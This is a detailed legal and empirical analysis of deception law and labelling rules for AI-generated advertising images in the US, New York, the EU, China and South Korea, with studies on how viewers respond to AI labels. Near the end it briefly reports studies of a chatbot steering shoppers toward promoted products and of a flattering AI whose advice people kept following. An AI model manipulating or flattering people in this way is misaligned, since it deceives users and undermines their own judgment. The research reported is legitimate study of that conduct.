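The researchers could not randomly assign people to be suspicious, so the low score in the last row may be partly due to the kind of person who suspects a picture. The labelled picture did not score significantly worse than the text. Still, a charity has little to gain from hiding the origin of such a picture, which at best did about as well as no picture.

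Although the pictures had the dramatic lighting typical of AI images, 148 people, or roughly three in ten of those who saw them without a label, took them for photographs. That would probably be a "significant minority" under the FTC's deception test.

### A coat for Amina

In picture (f), a shop asks customers to buy a coat for "Amina", a child generated by software. Many of the limits on enforcement against charities do not apply to the shop. The shop operates for profit, so the FTC can sue it directly. Its customers are buying a coat, so the EU directive and the British act apply. Many American states also regulate businesses that promise a charitable benefit with each sale.

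"Buy a coat for Amina" is an express claim about who will receive the coat, and it is false because Amina does not exist. An American regulator could presume that the claim is material. The First Amendment would not protect the shop, because it knew that it had invented her.

If the shop keeps the money and sends no coats, it has committed fraud, and using a photograph of a real child would not have changed that. Its position is better if it sends every coat to a children's shelter, because customers have then clothed a child who needed it. But it told them which child, presumably to make them more likely to buy. The promise would also have been false if Amina were real and a hundred customers had each bought her a coat.

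As with Tomás, an "AI-generated" label would not correct the false belief. The shop could instead write: "For every coat you buy, we will send one to the shelter. The girl in the picture is AI-generated and is not a real child." The picture would then be a symbol, so the shop would have no reason to name the girl, and it would need delivery records to support its promise.

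## Laws that require AI-generated advertising to be labelled

If a shop photographs its coat accurately and uses software to add only the woman wearing it, American deception law probably doesn't require the shop to disclose that she is artificial. But New York has required businesses that create such advertisements to disclose this since June 2026, and the European Union has required much the same since August 2026. These laws cover realistic pictures produced by software, without requiring proof that the picture affects a buyer's choice.

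France had a similar rule before image generators existed. Since October 2017, advertisers there who digitally slim or thicken a model's figure have had to print "photographie retouchée" (retouched photograph) with the picture, whether or not the change misleads anyone about the product.

### New York's synthetic performers

Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), a *synthetic performer* is a computer-made figure that meets three conditions:

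- somebody created, reproduced or modified it using generative AI or "a software algorithm";
- it is intended to give the impression of a human performer in a visual or audiovisual performance;
- viewers would not recognise it as any identifiable real performer.

*New York's Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law* (Neumann, 2026) describes New York as the first state to require disclosure when a commercial advertisement features an AI-generated human. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025, and it took effect on 9 June 2026 as section 396-b of the state's General Business Law.

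Because the definition includes the phrase "a software algorithm", the act may also require a disclosure for a realistic human figure that an animator built with ordinary 3D software. The third condition excludes recognisable people, so a generated copy of a film star praising a coat is not a synthetic performer. The star has to rely on the state's existing laws about the use of a person's likeness, which the act leaves unchanged.

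A business that "produces or creates" an advertisement for its goods or services must conspicuously disclose that a synthetic performer appears in it. The act does not specify the wording, size or position of the notice. The duty applies only if the business has actual knowledge of the synthetic performer, so a shop that receives a video from its agency and never asks whether the woman in it is real may not have to disclose anything. The FTC's rule on testimonials is stricter because it also applies to a business that should have known.

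It is also unclear who must make the disclosure when an agency produces the advertisement. The agency does not sell the coat, and the shop selling it arguably did not create the advertisement. A court would probably hold at least one of them responsible, but the wording does not settle which. Neumann notes that several of the act's provisions remain open to interpretation.

The act exempts audio advertisements and those that use AI solely to translate a human performer's words. It also exempts advertisements for films, television programmes, video games and similar works, provided that the advertisement uses the synthetic performer in a way consistent with its use in the work. Newspapers, broadcasters, streaming services and billboard owners are not liable for advertisements they merely carry. A charity that only asks for gifts probably falls outside the act, since it is not in the business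 of dealing in property or services.

Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026) points out that advertisements with a synthetic performer need a notice whether or not they are otherwise false or misleading. The advertisement need not mislead buyers about the product, but the law still concerns a false impression about the performer, because a figure counts only if it is intended to pass for a human performer. An obvious cartoon woman therefore needs no notice. New York has dropped the requirement that the false impression matter to buyers.

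The civil penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one, far below the maximum under the FTC's rule on testimonials. The act does not specify whether fifty videos in one campaign count as one violation or fifty. According to McDermott's *New York’s synthetic performer disclosure law*, the act does not expressly let private individuals sue, which suggests that the attorney general or another state authority will enforce it. A large retailer that ignores the law is more likely to be harmed by bad publicity than by the penalties.

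### What Europe means by a deep fake

The EU's general regulation of artificial intelligence, the AI Act, requires a *deployer*, a person or organisation that uses an AI system professionally, to disclose that a deep fake is artificial (Article 50(4)). The act defines a deep fake as an AI-generated or AI-manipulated image, audio or video that resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. This is broader than the usual meaning, a forged video of a real person, and can include a product image such as a picture of a kettle.

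How many AI-generated advertising images must be labelled under the EU's AI Act depends largely on the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The European Commission (2026) approved their content on 20 July, two weeks before the labelling duty took effect, but left formal adoption until all the translations were ready. The Commission's download page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted and offers them in 23 languages. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively.

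The Commission divides the definition into four criteria, all of which a picture must meet:

1. **Resemblance.** The picture must be highly similar to its subject, though not necessarily identical.
2. **An existing subject.** This includes anything that exists, could plausibly exist or could plausibly have existed.
3. **A person, object, place, entity or event.** Realistic human avatars count as persons and consumer goods as objects. "Entities" means animals and other living things, and "events" includes scenes of people using a service.
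4. **A false appearance of being authentic or truthful.** Viewers could be misled about how the content came to exist or about whether it is factually correct.

The second criterion extends the law furthest. In ordinary English, a generated customer who resembles no living person is not an "existing" person. The Commission includes such people because an invented person who looks real can be a major source of deception. This reading serves the act's purpose but stretches its wording, and an advertiser facing a fine could argue in court that "existing" has its usual meaning. The Commission excludes subjects that defy nature and cannot mislead anyone, such as dragons, elephants driving cars and people flying without machines.

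The fourth criterion makes the test different from consumer law. A picture is authentic if its source or creation process is what it purports to be, and truthful if its content is accurate. Since the definition says "authentic or truthful", an accurate picture can still qualify as a deep fake if viewers would wrongly take it for a photograph. The deployer need not have intended to mislead anyone. A photorealistic picture is more likely to qualify, but the Commission also considers the picture's message, where people will see it and what they expect there. Cinema audiences, for example, do not expect the scenery behind the actors to be real.

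In a footnote, the Commission adds that this criterion is "independent" of deception under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. The authorities therefore need not consider whether the picture would change anyone's transactional decision.

The two laws also differ in which viewers count. The directive refers to the average consumer, but under the guidelines the deployer must also consider everyone else who can reasonably be expected to see the content, including children, elderly people and others who know little about AI. If a picture would falsely appear authentic to these viewers, that may be enough to make it a deep fake. A shop that advertises on a social network used by all ages therefore cannot rely on young adults' skill at spotting generated faces. The shop does not have to allow for strangers copying the picture elsewhere, and a picture in a subscribers' newsletter does not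 automatically count as a picture for the general public.

### Talking mice and a flattering kettle

The Commission's advertising examples show how it expects these criteria to work. A generated video of mice arguing in human language about cheese is not a deep fake, even though a cheese company is using it to sell cheese. A generated video of a celebrity influencer in a promotion is one. For product pictures, Bird & Bird's *When marketing meets GenAI* (2026) considers the distinction between two examples especially important in practice:

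- A real product, such as a car, against a generated background is not a deep fake, as long as the advertisement is not likely to mislead people about the product's appearance, characteristics or use.
- A generated image of a product is a deep fake if it can mislead people about those things, for example by making the product look better than it is.

Small edits are also unlikely to require a label. The Commission's examples are colour correction, adjusted lighting, and backgrounds extended or replaced for clearly aesthetic purposes.

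These examples do not settle whether an accurate AI-generated picture needs a label. Suppose a manufacturer generates an entire picture of a kettle, and the kettle in it looks exactly like the real one. The general definition suggests that the picture needs a label, because no camera recorded it and so it is not authentic. But the product example concerns pictures that mislead people about the product itself, which this one does not. An advertiser could reasonably argue that the product example should prevail because it is more specific. A cautious advertiser would add the label, since the guidelines do not state that accuracy is a defence.

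The second example also comes close to the consumer-law test, though the Commission says the definition is independent of that test. A picture that makes a kettle look better than it is may already be a misleading advertisement. If it is, labelling it would satisfy the AI Act but would not make it lawful, because the Commission states that the duty to label does not permit anyone to publish misleading advertising.

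### Advertisements as creative works

Article 50(4) has a lighter rule for works that are "evidently" artistic, creative, satirical or fictional. The deployer must still disclose the deep fake but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work, for example in the opening credits. An advertiser may therefore hope to avoid a prominent label by calling its film a creative work.

The Commission interprets this exception narrowly. It excludes content that is exclusively commercial and recognisable as such, and content whose nature might be unclear to the audience. Some advertisements may qualify, but if one is both creative and informative, the ordinary rule applies. The Commission's examples of content that does not qualify are a teleshopping video in which simulated consumers use a product and a video in which a realistic synthetic influencer tests a sponsored product and shows only what the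 product does. An advertiser could make a better case for a short fictional film that mentions its product at the end.

### Who must label, and what it costs not to

An advertising agency that uses an image generator is a deployer, but its individual designers are not. A company that commissions an advertisement without deciding whether or how the agency uses AI is not a deployer either. The Danish companies that blamed their agencies for invented customers might therefore have a defence under Article 50(4) if they had no say in the use of AI, but they would still be responsible for misleading marketing under consumer law. A platform or broadcaster that only distributes the advertisement has no duty to label it under Article 50(4).

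A business outside the EU must comply if it foresees people in the EU seeing the content, and the Commission counts posting a deep fake on the globally accessible internet as meeting this test. The duty also covers charities, because it applies to professional use whether or not anything is sold. An appeal showing a realistic child who does not exist therefore needs a label in the EU, even though the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive generally does not apply to requests for donations. Deep fakes that an advertiser generated before 2 August 2026 do not need a label, although the Commission encourages one.

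National authorities enforce the duty, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized businesses, the maximum is the lower of the two, so a shop with a turnover of €1 million can be fined at most €30,000.

### What the European label looks like

Article 50 requires a clear disclosure no later than the viewer's first exposure but does not prescribe its form. In June 2026, the European Commission (2026) published a voluntary code of practice that describes the form in detail. Under the code, the main element of the label on pictures and videos is the acronym "AI" in capitals, unless a national language law requires a translation. People must be able to notice the label without clicking on anything or looking for long. The code gives the top right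 corner as an example of a suitable place.

A video needs the label at the start and, where possible, at regular intervals, because people may join late or see only a clip. At a minimum, the label must reappear after interruptions such as advertising breaks. Audio-only deep fakes need a short spoken disclaimer at the beginning. A recognisable sound can replace it if the public has been told enough about what the sound means. New York, by contrast, exempts audio advertisements.

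The Commission also provides free icons. It tested designs on people in several EU countries and found that those with an explanatory word were noticeably clearer, so one icon reads "AI generated" and another "AI modified". Signatories may still use "AI" alone, which is a weak point in the code. In an advertisement for a kettle, "AI" could mean that software generated the image, that it adjusted the lighting, or that the kettle has a voice assistant.

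The code's drafters explain that the label informs people about the content's origin, not its trustworthiness.

The European Commission (2026) counted 266 signatories to the code on 18 November, of which 219 had signed the section for deployers. They include Lufthansa, the jeweller Bulgari, the advertising group Dentsu and several offices of the agency McCann. The authorities will generally check signatories against the code, while a business that has not signed must explain how its own measures comply and can expect more questions.

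### Labels in China and South Korea

China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, in force since 1 September 2025, are broader because they also give duties to platforms. They require an explicit label that people can see or hear and an implicit one in the file's metadata. The company that runs the image generator is responsible for both. Users may ask for a file without a visible label, but they then become responsible for labelling it. Anyone who publishes the result on a platform must declare that it is AI-generated, and the platform must check the metadata and add a notice. If the metadata is missing but the platform finds other signs of AI, it must mark the content as suspected AI material. A shop that advertises with a generated picture must follow these rules whether or not the picture misleads buyers.

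South Korea's government announced in December 2025 that it would require labels on AI-generated advertisements. It presented the plan as a response to advertisements with invented experts and faked celebrities, which deception law in most countries already prohibits.

### The retailers' objection

In June 2026, the trade association EuroCommerce, whose members include Amazon, H&M, Inditex and Ikea, wrote to the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, about the AI Act's transparency rules. EuroCommerce asked her to exempt AI-generated advertisements that are not intended to mislead people, according to Claims Journal's *AI-Generated Ads Should Be Exempt From EU Transparency Rules, Retail Association Says* (2026). Its examples were a living room generated around a sofa and product pictures that a retailer had enhanced for presentation.

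The association argued that retailers would otherwise have to label such a large share of their content that each label would be less useful. The amount of content is large. The online retailer Zalando has reported that AI cut its content production costs by 90 per cent, and H&M and Zara use generated clones of their models.

The guidelines, published a month later, give the retailers part of what they wanted. A real sofa in a generated living room will usually need no label, as with the car. But an "enhanced" product picture needs a label if it makes the product look better than it is. The Commission was sensible not to make the advertiser's intention the test, because a retailer can enhance a picture of a sofa with no wish to deceive anyone and still send customers a duller sofa than they expected.

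The retailers' argument about dilution is stronger for accurate pictures. If an AI-generated picture that shows a kettle exactly as it is carries the same "AI" icon as one that gives the kettle a better finish, shoppers cannot use the icon to tell which picture is accurate. Narrowing the law to misleading pictures would not solve the problem, because shops should correct or remove those pictures. A label meant to tell people how a picture was made has to appear on harmless pictures too.

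### Can an American state compel the notice?

An advertiser could also object that New York's labelling requirement is compelled speech. The Supreme Court's *Riley* decision makes it difficult to impose such a requirement on charities' appeals, but commercial advertising has less protection.

In the leading case, *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed the state to require that disclosure. Under *Zauderer*, a state may generally require an advertiser to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

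The Court took a stricter view in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018). California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice about free or low-cost state services that included abortion, and unlicensed centres to disclose in their advertising that they were unlicensed. The Court held that *Zauderer* did not cover the first notice, because that notice concerned the state's services and a controversial subject. It found the second unduly burdensome, partly because its fixed wording could drown out a short advertisement and partly because California had not shown that the harm it wanted to prevent was more than hypothetical.

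New York's law compares well with California's on most of these points. The advertiser discloses a fact about its own advertisement, chooses the wording and can probably keep it to a few words. It is debatable whether AI is a "controversial" subject, but an advertiser can say that a figure is synthetic without saying whether that is good.

It is harder to say what harm the notice prevents. Federal courts in New York follow the Second Circuit, which dealt with a similar problem in *International Dairy Foods Association v. Amestoy* (1996). Vermont had required labels on milk from cows treated with a synthetic growth hormone, although the state did not claim that the hormone made the milk unsafe. The court blocked the requirement, holding that consumer curiosity alone was not a strong enough reason to compel even an accurate statement. In 2001 it upheld Vermont's labels on lamps containing mercury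 and limited the milk ruling to cases where the state's only reason was consumer curiosity.

New York's better argument is that, without the notice, people who see a realistic figure would wrongly believe they are watching a human being. The definition supports this argument because it covers only figures intended to create that impression. If the state argued only that people like to know whether a model is real, an advertiser could compare the notice to the milk label. An advertiser would also reply that *Zauderer* was about clients who could lose money, whereas a buyer whose coat is exactly as pictured loses nothing. The notice will probably survive, but the state would be in a stronger position with evidence that viewers actually mistake these figures for people and care about the difference. The FTC would need much the same evidence to prove materiality.

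### The FTC's claim about state AI laws

Advertisers might also hope that federal policy will displace state labelling laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the FTC to issue a policy statement on state laws that require AI models to alter their "truthful outputs". The FTC published its proposal the following July, after a 2–0 vote. The FTC argues that a company may deceive consumers who expect accuracy if it secretly steers an AI system towards ideological goals. It says Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act appears to push companies into doing this, and describes such a law as "impliedly preempted" (overridden by federal law) to the extent that it conflicts with federal regulation.

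This claim does not apply to New York's advertising law. The FTC objects to laws that make an AI system's answers less accurate. Section 396-b requires the advertiser to add a true statement to its own advertisement and does not change the system's output. An advertiser can easily comply with both New York's law and Section 5. A state law that required image generators to print a visible notice on every picture would be closer to what the FTC objects to, because it would change the output, but the notice would make the picture more informative, not less accurate.

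Even for Colorado, the claim is doubtful. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), three advocacy groups, argued in a joint comment that the FTC cannot override state AI laws that Congress has left in place. They also objected that the disclaimers the FTC wants from AI companies would themselves be compelled speech, and compared the proposal to a rule that newspapers must change their editorial practices or carry a permanent disclaimer about their accuracy.

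That objection does not easily apply to New York's notice. The government must judge contested opinions to decide whether a chatbot's answers are politically slanted, whereas whether a woman in a coat advertisement is a real person is a question of fact, and the advertiser usually knows the answer.

The FTC's statement was still a proposal when public comment closed on 31 July 2026. A final version would give the agency's interpretation of the law, and a court would still have to decide whether federal law overrode any particular state statute.

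### How many advertisers comply

The largest count so far comes from Resemble AI, a company that sells software for detecting synthetic media. In September 2026, after both laws had taken effect, it collected Facebook and Instagram advertisements from Meta's public archive by searching for the names of 509 companies. Rijo (2026) reports in *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* that the company's software flagged 3,379 of 37,768 image and video files as AI-generated or manipulated, about one in eleven. Only two of the flagged files had accompanying advertising text that mentioned AI. The company also checked 971 files for metadata about their origin and found none.

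Resemble AI has a commercial interest in these results, and the report's last page advertises its detection products. It also used its own software to decide which files were fake, so any mistakes by the software affect the total. The total may also miss some fakes, because the company did not scan the audio in its main collection. In a smaller set of betting and cryptocurrency advertisements, audio alone accounted for 62 of 142 detections.

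The figure of two in 3,379 is not a rate of lawbreaking, for several reasons:

- Only 46 per cent of the fakes that the company classified showed a person, and New York's law applies only to human figures.
- About 70 per cent were photorealistic. Many of the others would probably not be deep fakes under the AI Act.
- Some advertisers may have generated their files before 2 August, in which case the EU does not require a label.
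- Meta's archive omits American commercial advertisements that have stopped running, so the company could not establish where most of the advertisements had appeared.
- A search of the advertising text would miss a label inside the picture, which is where the EU's code recommends putting it.

The last point could make a large difference, and counting the labels inside the pictures would be more useful than scanning more text. Still, Resemble AI found generated clips that imitated customers' own phone videos, and an advertiser who leaves a disclosure out of such a clip's text has at least missed the easiest place to put one.

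### The coat under three tests

The table compares the coat shop's six pictures under deception law and both labelling laws. The last row adds the silent AI-generated model, whose coat is accurate in every detail.

| Picture | Is it deceptive? | New York notice? | EU label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Dragon in the coat | No, if the coat is accurate | No | No |
| (b) Real coat on an invented mountain | No, if the coat suits the weather shown | No | Probably not |
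| (c) Coat with a thicker weave | Very likely | No | Yes |
| (d) Water running off the coat | Yes, if the coat is not waterproof; probably also in the US if the shop offers the video as a real test | Only if a synthetic performer appears | Probably |
| (e) Woman who has worn it for three winters | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (f) Appeal to buy a coat for Amina | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Silent generated model in an accurate coat | Probably not | Probably | Very likely |

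How New York's law applies to Amina and the silent model depends on the word "performance". A woman walking through the rain in a video is clearly performing. Whether a still portrait counts as a performance is less certain, although the act covers visual as well as audiovisual performances, and human models are paid to pose in coats.

Picture (d) probably needs a label under European law even if the coat is waterproof, because viewers could mistake the generated rain for real footage. The shop's strongest counterargument would be that viewers of a polished commercial do not expect such scenes to show real events. That argument fails if the shop has made the video look like a customer's phone clip.

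Picture (c) is very likely deceptive, yet New York requires no notice because there is no person in it.

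## What labels do to viewers, and when they cure a misleading picture

If the shop prints "AI-generated" in the corner of picture (c), it meets the European labelling duty, but buyers may still expect thicker wool than they will get. A notice cures a misleading picture only if it corrects the false belief of viewers who see it. The FTC has decided many cases about when that happens, and researchers have recently tested how people respond to AI labels.

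### Qualifying a claim and contradicting it

Advertising lawyers often reduce the law to the rule that a disclosure may qualify a claim but may not contradict it, and Britain's CAP Code contains the rule in nearly those words. Suppose picture (b) shows the real coat with a generated scarf. The label "Scarf not included" qualifies the picture, because the coat is still as shown. The label "The real cloth is thinner" under picture (c) contradicts the picture, because the shop would be attracting buyers with a thick coat while denying in small print that it sells one.

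The FTC made a similar distinction in a case against the appliance maker Litton, which had advertised a survey of independent service technicians. Fine print disclosed that the survey covered only agencies Litton had authorised, and the commissioners held that this did not correct the headline. They also accepted some of the fine print, "Litton and one other brand", because it disclosed "a qualification of only limited relevance".

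A correction that people cannot avoid may work even for a bold headline. In a 1973 case, the FTC found that the text of a contest advertisement corrected its headline, because nobody could enter the contest without reading the text. In 1976 an appeals court overruled the FTC's decision that no qualifying words could correct the slogan "Instant Tax Refund". An online shopper, however, can buy a coat without reading a label in the corner of its picture.

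The 1983 statement also warns that "pro forma" disclaimers, which an advertiser adds as a formality, may not cure a deceptive message. Its example is Listerine, whose maker conceded that the mouthwash did not absolutely prevent colds but still promised fewer of them. Putting the same "AI-generated" tag on every synthetic image is close to a pro forma disclaimer.

A notice must also be legible and understandable, and viewers must see it when they need it. Loeb & Loeb expects the FTC to want an AI disclosure on screen during the claim or scene it concerns. In Nissan's ad, the notice disappeared before the truck reached the dune.

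Even a notice that everyone reads may correct the wrong belief. Taken literally, "AI-generated" corrects only the belief that a camera recorded the scene, but someone buying a coat also needs to know whether it looks like the picture.

Viewers sometimes use an "AI-generated" label to judge whether a post is true, as well as how its image was made. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with misleading AI-generated images, some of which had a label underneath. Participants rated "AI-generated" as much more helpful than "Misleading" for understanding how the image was made. On average, they also said it helped them at least somewhat to judge whether the post was true. The label may therefore make some buyers doubt a misleading picture of a coat, but it gives them the same reason to doubt an accurate one.

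### Whether AI-made advertisements sell

Advertisers have little reason to resist a label unless they think it will reduce their sales. Testing whether it does starts with measuring how synthetic images perform when viewers are not told that the images are synthetic.

Exner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025), in *AI in disguise*, studied Taboola, a company that places advertisements on news sites and gave its advertisers a free image generator in 2023. They found 1,186 cases in which one advertiser had launched both generated and human-made pictures for the same product on the same day, with 4,633 advertisements in all. The generated pictures attracted clicks at about the same rate as the human-made ones, and the small difference was not statistically significant.

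The researchers also asked five people to judge how artificial each picture looked. The average click rates were:

| Picture | Did not look like AI | Looked like AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 0.79% | 0.62% |
| Human-made | 0.67% | 0.55% |

Human-made pictures also did worse when they looked AI-generated, so part of the penalty may be for garish or unconvincing pictures, whatever their origin. But in the full analysis, looking artificial hurt the generated pictures more. In campaigns aimed at purchases, the researchers found no significant difference in the share of clicks that led to a sale.

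Results from other field tests range from no difference to a clear advantage for AI. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) reports that ads on X performed similarly over about 4.9 million showings, whether pairs of people or people working with an AI system had made them. INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026) describes a system that generated pictures for an outdoor activities company, predicted which would attract the most clicks, and beat human designers. Careful selection may explain much of its success.

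### What happens when viewers are told

Researchers at New York University and Emory University tested a label disclosing the use of AI on the Google Display Network, which places banner advertisements on websites and in apps. According to NYU Stern, the university's business school, advertisements that AI created from scratch attracted up to 19 per cent more clicks than those by human experts. Using AI to modify a human design brought no significant improvement. Disclosure reduced the click rate by 31.5 per cent.

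That last figure combines the effect of the label with the effect of using a different picture. The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* explains that the researchers compared the labelled advertisements with unlabelled human-made ones. If the labelled pictures were as good as the fully generated ones, the label reduced their clicks by more than 31.5 per cent. If they were as weak as some of the modified ones, the reduction due to the label was smaller.

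MediaCat's *AI disclosure* reports research in which disclosure lowered click rates by 2.23 percentage points. The advertisements in that research must have started with a much higher click rate than Taboola's, which fewer than one in a hundred viewers clicked. People who saw the disclosure thought the advertiser had made little effort and inferred that the product was low quality. The effect was stronger for handmade goods and weaker when the advertiser emphasised the efficiency of its machines. A label would therefore harm the potter with the generated barn more than a factory that makes plastic bowls.

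EMARKETER's *AI in ads isn’t the problem for most consumers* describes a study by the research company MediaScience in which 900 Americans watched video advertisements with no label, a short text label early in the video, a slightly later one, a label throughout or an icon throughout. None of the labels significantly reduced how well people remembered or liked the advertisement, or how often they chose the brand. TV Technology's *Study: AI Labeling Does Not Hurt Video Ad Performance* reports that people did become more aware that AI had made the advertisement, so they had not simply missed the labels.

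If MediaScience divided its participants equally, each group had about 180 people. A study with groups of that size would often miss an effect smaller than about 0.3 standard deviations. That is twice the effect that Wittenberg and colleagues found for an "AI-generated" label on belief. The MediaScience study is therefore good evidence against a large penalty for well-made video advertisements but weak evidence against a modest one. People in a study also have to watch the advertisement, while someone browsing a website can ignore a banner.

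How much the advertiser explains may matter too. SERVSIG, a network of researchers who study services, describes four experiments with about 1,175 people in which a clearer account of AI's role made the process more credible and improved attitudes towards the advertisement. By contrast, Kerim, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Transparency*, found that wording that suggested more automation made people like the advertisement less and see it as less authentic. Their eye tracking also showed that labels drew early glances away from the persuasive content.

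Evidence from outside advertising mostly suggests that disclosing AI use reduces trust. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarises 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. It also describes work by Li and Lu in which readers reacted better to generated news images if the publisher said it used them to protect somebody's privacy rather than to save money. They still trusted the publisher less than if it had used a photograph.

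### Labels that nobody sees

A label can't cure a misleading picture if viewers overlook it. In *Human or AI?*, Lockhart and Tessono (2025) recruited 2,472 Canadians and recreated each person's Facebook feed with two AI-generated posts added. Participants saw either no label, a small label, or a full-screen notice that they had to dismiss before viewing the post.

The small label made no significant difference to whether people believed the posts or would share them. When the researchers asked whether the labelling had been effective, 39 per cent of those who had seen the small label said yes, the same share as among those who had seen no label. Of those shown the full-screen notice, 60 per cent said yes, mostly because it was hard to miss. The notice also kept many people from seeing the posts, but it did not change belief or willingness to share among those who did see them.

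Some participants in the Wittenberg study said they missed the label at first glance, even though they saw only one post. Shoppers scrolling through a feed look at each item only briefly, so they may miss labels more often. An advertiser that wants to rely on a label to cure a false impression should test whether its customers see the label.

### What labels do to the pictures without them

If shops label some of their generated pictures, people may conclude that the rest are photographs. Researchers call this an *implied authenticity effect*. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) tested it on 877 German Instagram users in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*. Each participant saw 12 posts, six with real photographs and six with AI-made or AI-altered pictures. For two thirds of the participants, three of the six AI posts carried a label. Participants then judged whether the event in each picture had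 really happened.

On a scale from 0 to 1, a label lowered belief in the labelled picture by about 0.09, and seeing labels on some pictures raised belief in the unlabelled ones by about 0.02. The increase was clearest for real photographs, which is a benefit. It was smaller and not statistically significant for unlabelled AI pictures, but the study was too small to rule out an effect. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* describes two larger experiments on political posts, with 11,044 people, in which partial labelling also made unlabelled content seem more authentic.

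This could gradually strengthen the legal case against leaving generated pictures unlabelled, because a buyer who has learned to expect labels has more reason to believe that an unlabelled picture of a kettle is a photograph. The effect so far is small, and both studies used news or political pictures. Advertisers have also labelled so few of their generated pictures that most shoppers probably don't expect labels yet.

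### "AI-generated" or "misleading"

A label can describe how a picture was made or warn that it may mislead. The evidence is mixed on whether these two kinds of label work differently. In the first Wittenberg experiment, "AI-generated" lowered belief in a post's claims by 0.14 standard deviations, and "Manipulated" lowered it by 0.27. In the second, a label that combined the AI notice with a warning that the image could mislead lowered belief by 0.34. "AI-generated" alone hardly changed whether people intended to share or like the post. Pawelczyk and colleagues found no difference between "AI-generated" and "Misleading". They suggest that people treat any label as a general signal to be careful and pay little attention to its wording.

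A signal of that kind does not help people tell good pictures from bad ones. All the posts in the Wittenberg experiments were misleading, so a fall in belief was an improvement. Other researchers have included true claims:

- Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested news headlines on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The label made headlines seem less accurate whether they were true or false, and whether a person or a machine had written them. Participants did not think that "AI-generated" meant "false", but they assumed that AI had done all the work.
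- *The Unintended Consequences* reports that a label on an AI-generated image lowered belief in the post around it even when the post was true.
- The Debrief describes an experiment with over 400 people in which an AI label made false posts about science more credible and true ones less so.

Advertisers face a particular risk when viewers assume that AI made the whole of a labeled image. If a shop labels picture (b) "AI-generated" because its mountain is synthetic, some buyers may wrongly conclude that the software also invented the coat. The longer label "Background generated with AI" would avoid this.

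### Persuasion that survives the label

Labels appear to weaken arguments even less than they weaken pictures. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policy. Some participants believed the messages came from AI, and others believed they came from a human expert. The messages changed participants' views by almost 10 percentage points on average, according to PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing*, and the label did not reduce that change.

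However, that label was unusually flattering. According to the paper's 2025 preprint, participants read that the text came from an "expert AI model" trained in American policy. A notice in an advertisement would not describe the AI as an expert, and might do more damage.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports an experiment closer to actual selling, in which participants shopped with a chatbot that steered them towards certain products. When the researchers labelled the promoted products, the persuasion rate fell by 5.7 percentage points to 55.5 per cent, but the drop was not statistically significant. The label disclosed the seller's motive, and one might expect buyers to care about that more than about the seller's use of AI.

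*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar pattern among 2,610 people who received advice from a flattering AI system. A plain AI notice changed nothing. Warnings about the flattery made people see the system as less objective but had little effect on whether they followed its advice.

Labels reduced belief in pictures of news events but did not weaken written arguments. This may be because an argument can be equally good whoever wrote it, so readers have no strong reason to discard it when they learn a machine wrote it. A picture offered as a record of an event, however, loses much of its value as evidence if the event never happened. This explanation also fits the Colgate ruling, under which a picture's origin matters most when the advertiser offers the picture as proof.

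### Whether buyers care about AI or distrust the label

A regulator trying to prove that AI origin is material could begin with the fall in clicks on the Google network. If people act differently once they know that a picture is synthetic, the information appears to meet the FTC's definition of materiality. The advertiser would answer that the label caused the fall, and that a label can put people off for several reasons:

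- **They prefer pictures of real things.** This would support the regulator even if the picture is accurate, since under *Algoma* buyers need not justify their preferences.
- **They take the label as a hint that the product is worse than it looks.** They then care about the product, not about AI, and if the picture is accurate, the hint is wrong.
- **They become wary of anything with a notice on it.** Their reaction then shows nothing about AI.

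There is some evidence for each. The buyers who inferred low quality from a disclosure were treating it as information about the product. General wariness would explain why "AI-generated" and "Misleading" had the same effect in Germany. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), researchers recorded people's brain activity and eye movements while they looked at faces, some of which were mislabeled. Even wrong labels almost immediately affected how people processed a face, before they had fully evaluated it.

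Wariness of notices cannot be the whole explanation, because people also react when they only suspect an image is AI-generated. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults a news article with either a real photograph or a matching AI image. Those who thought the image was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the publisher's newsletter, even when it was a real photograph. But people who already distrust a publisher may be quicker to suspect its pictures, so the suspicion may not have caused the whole difference.

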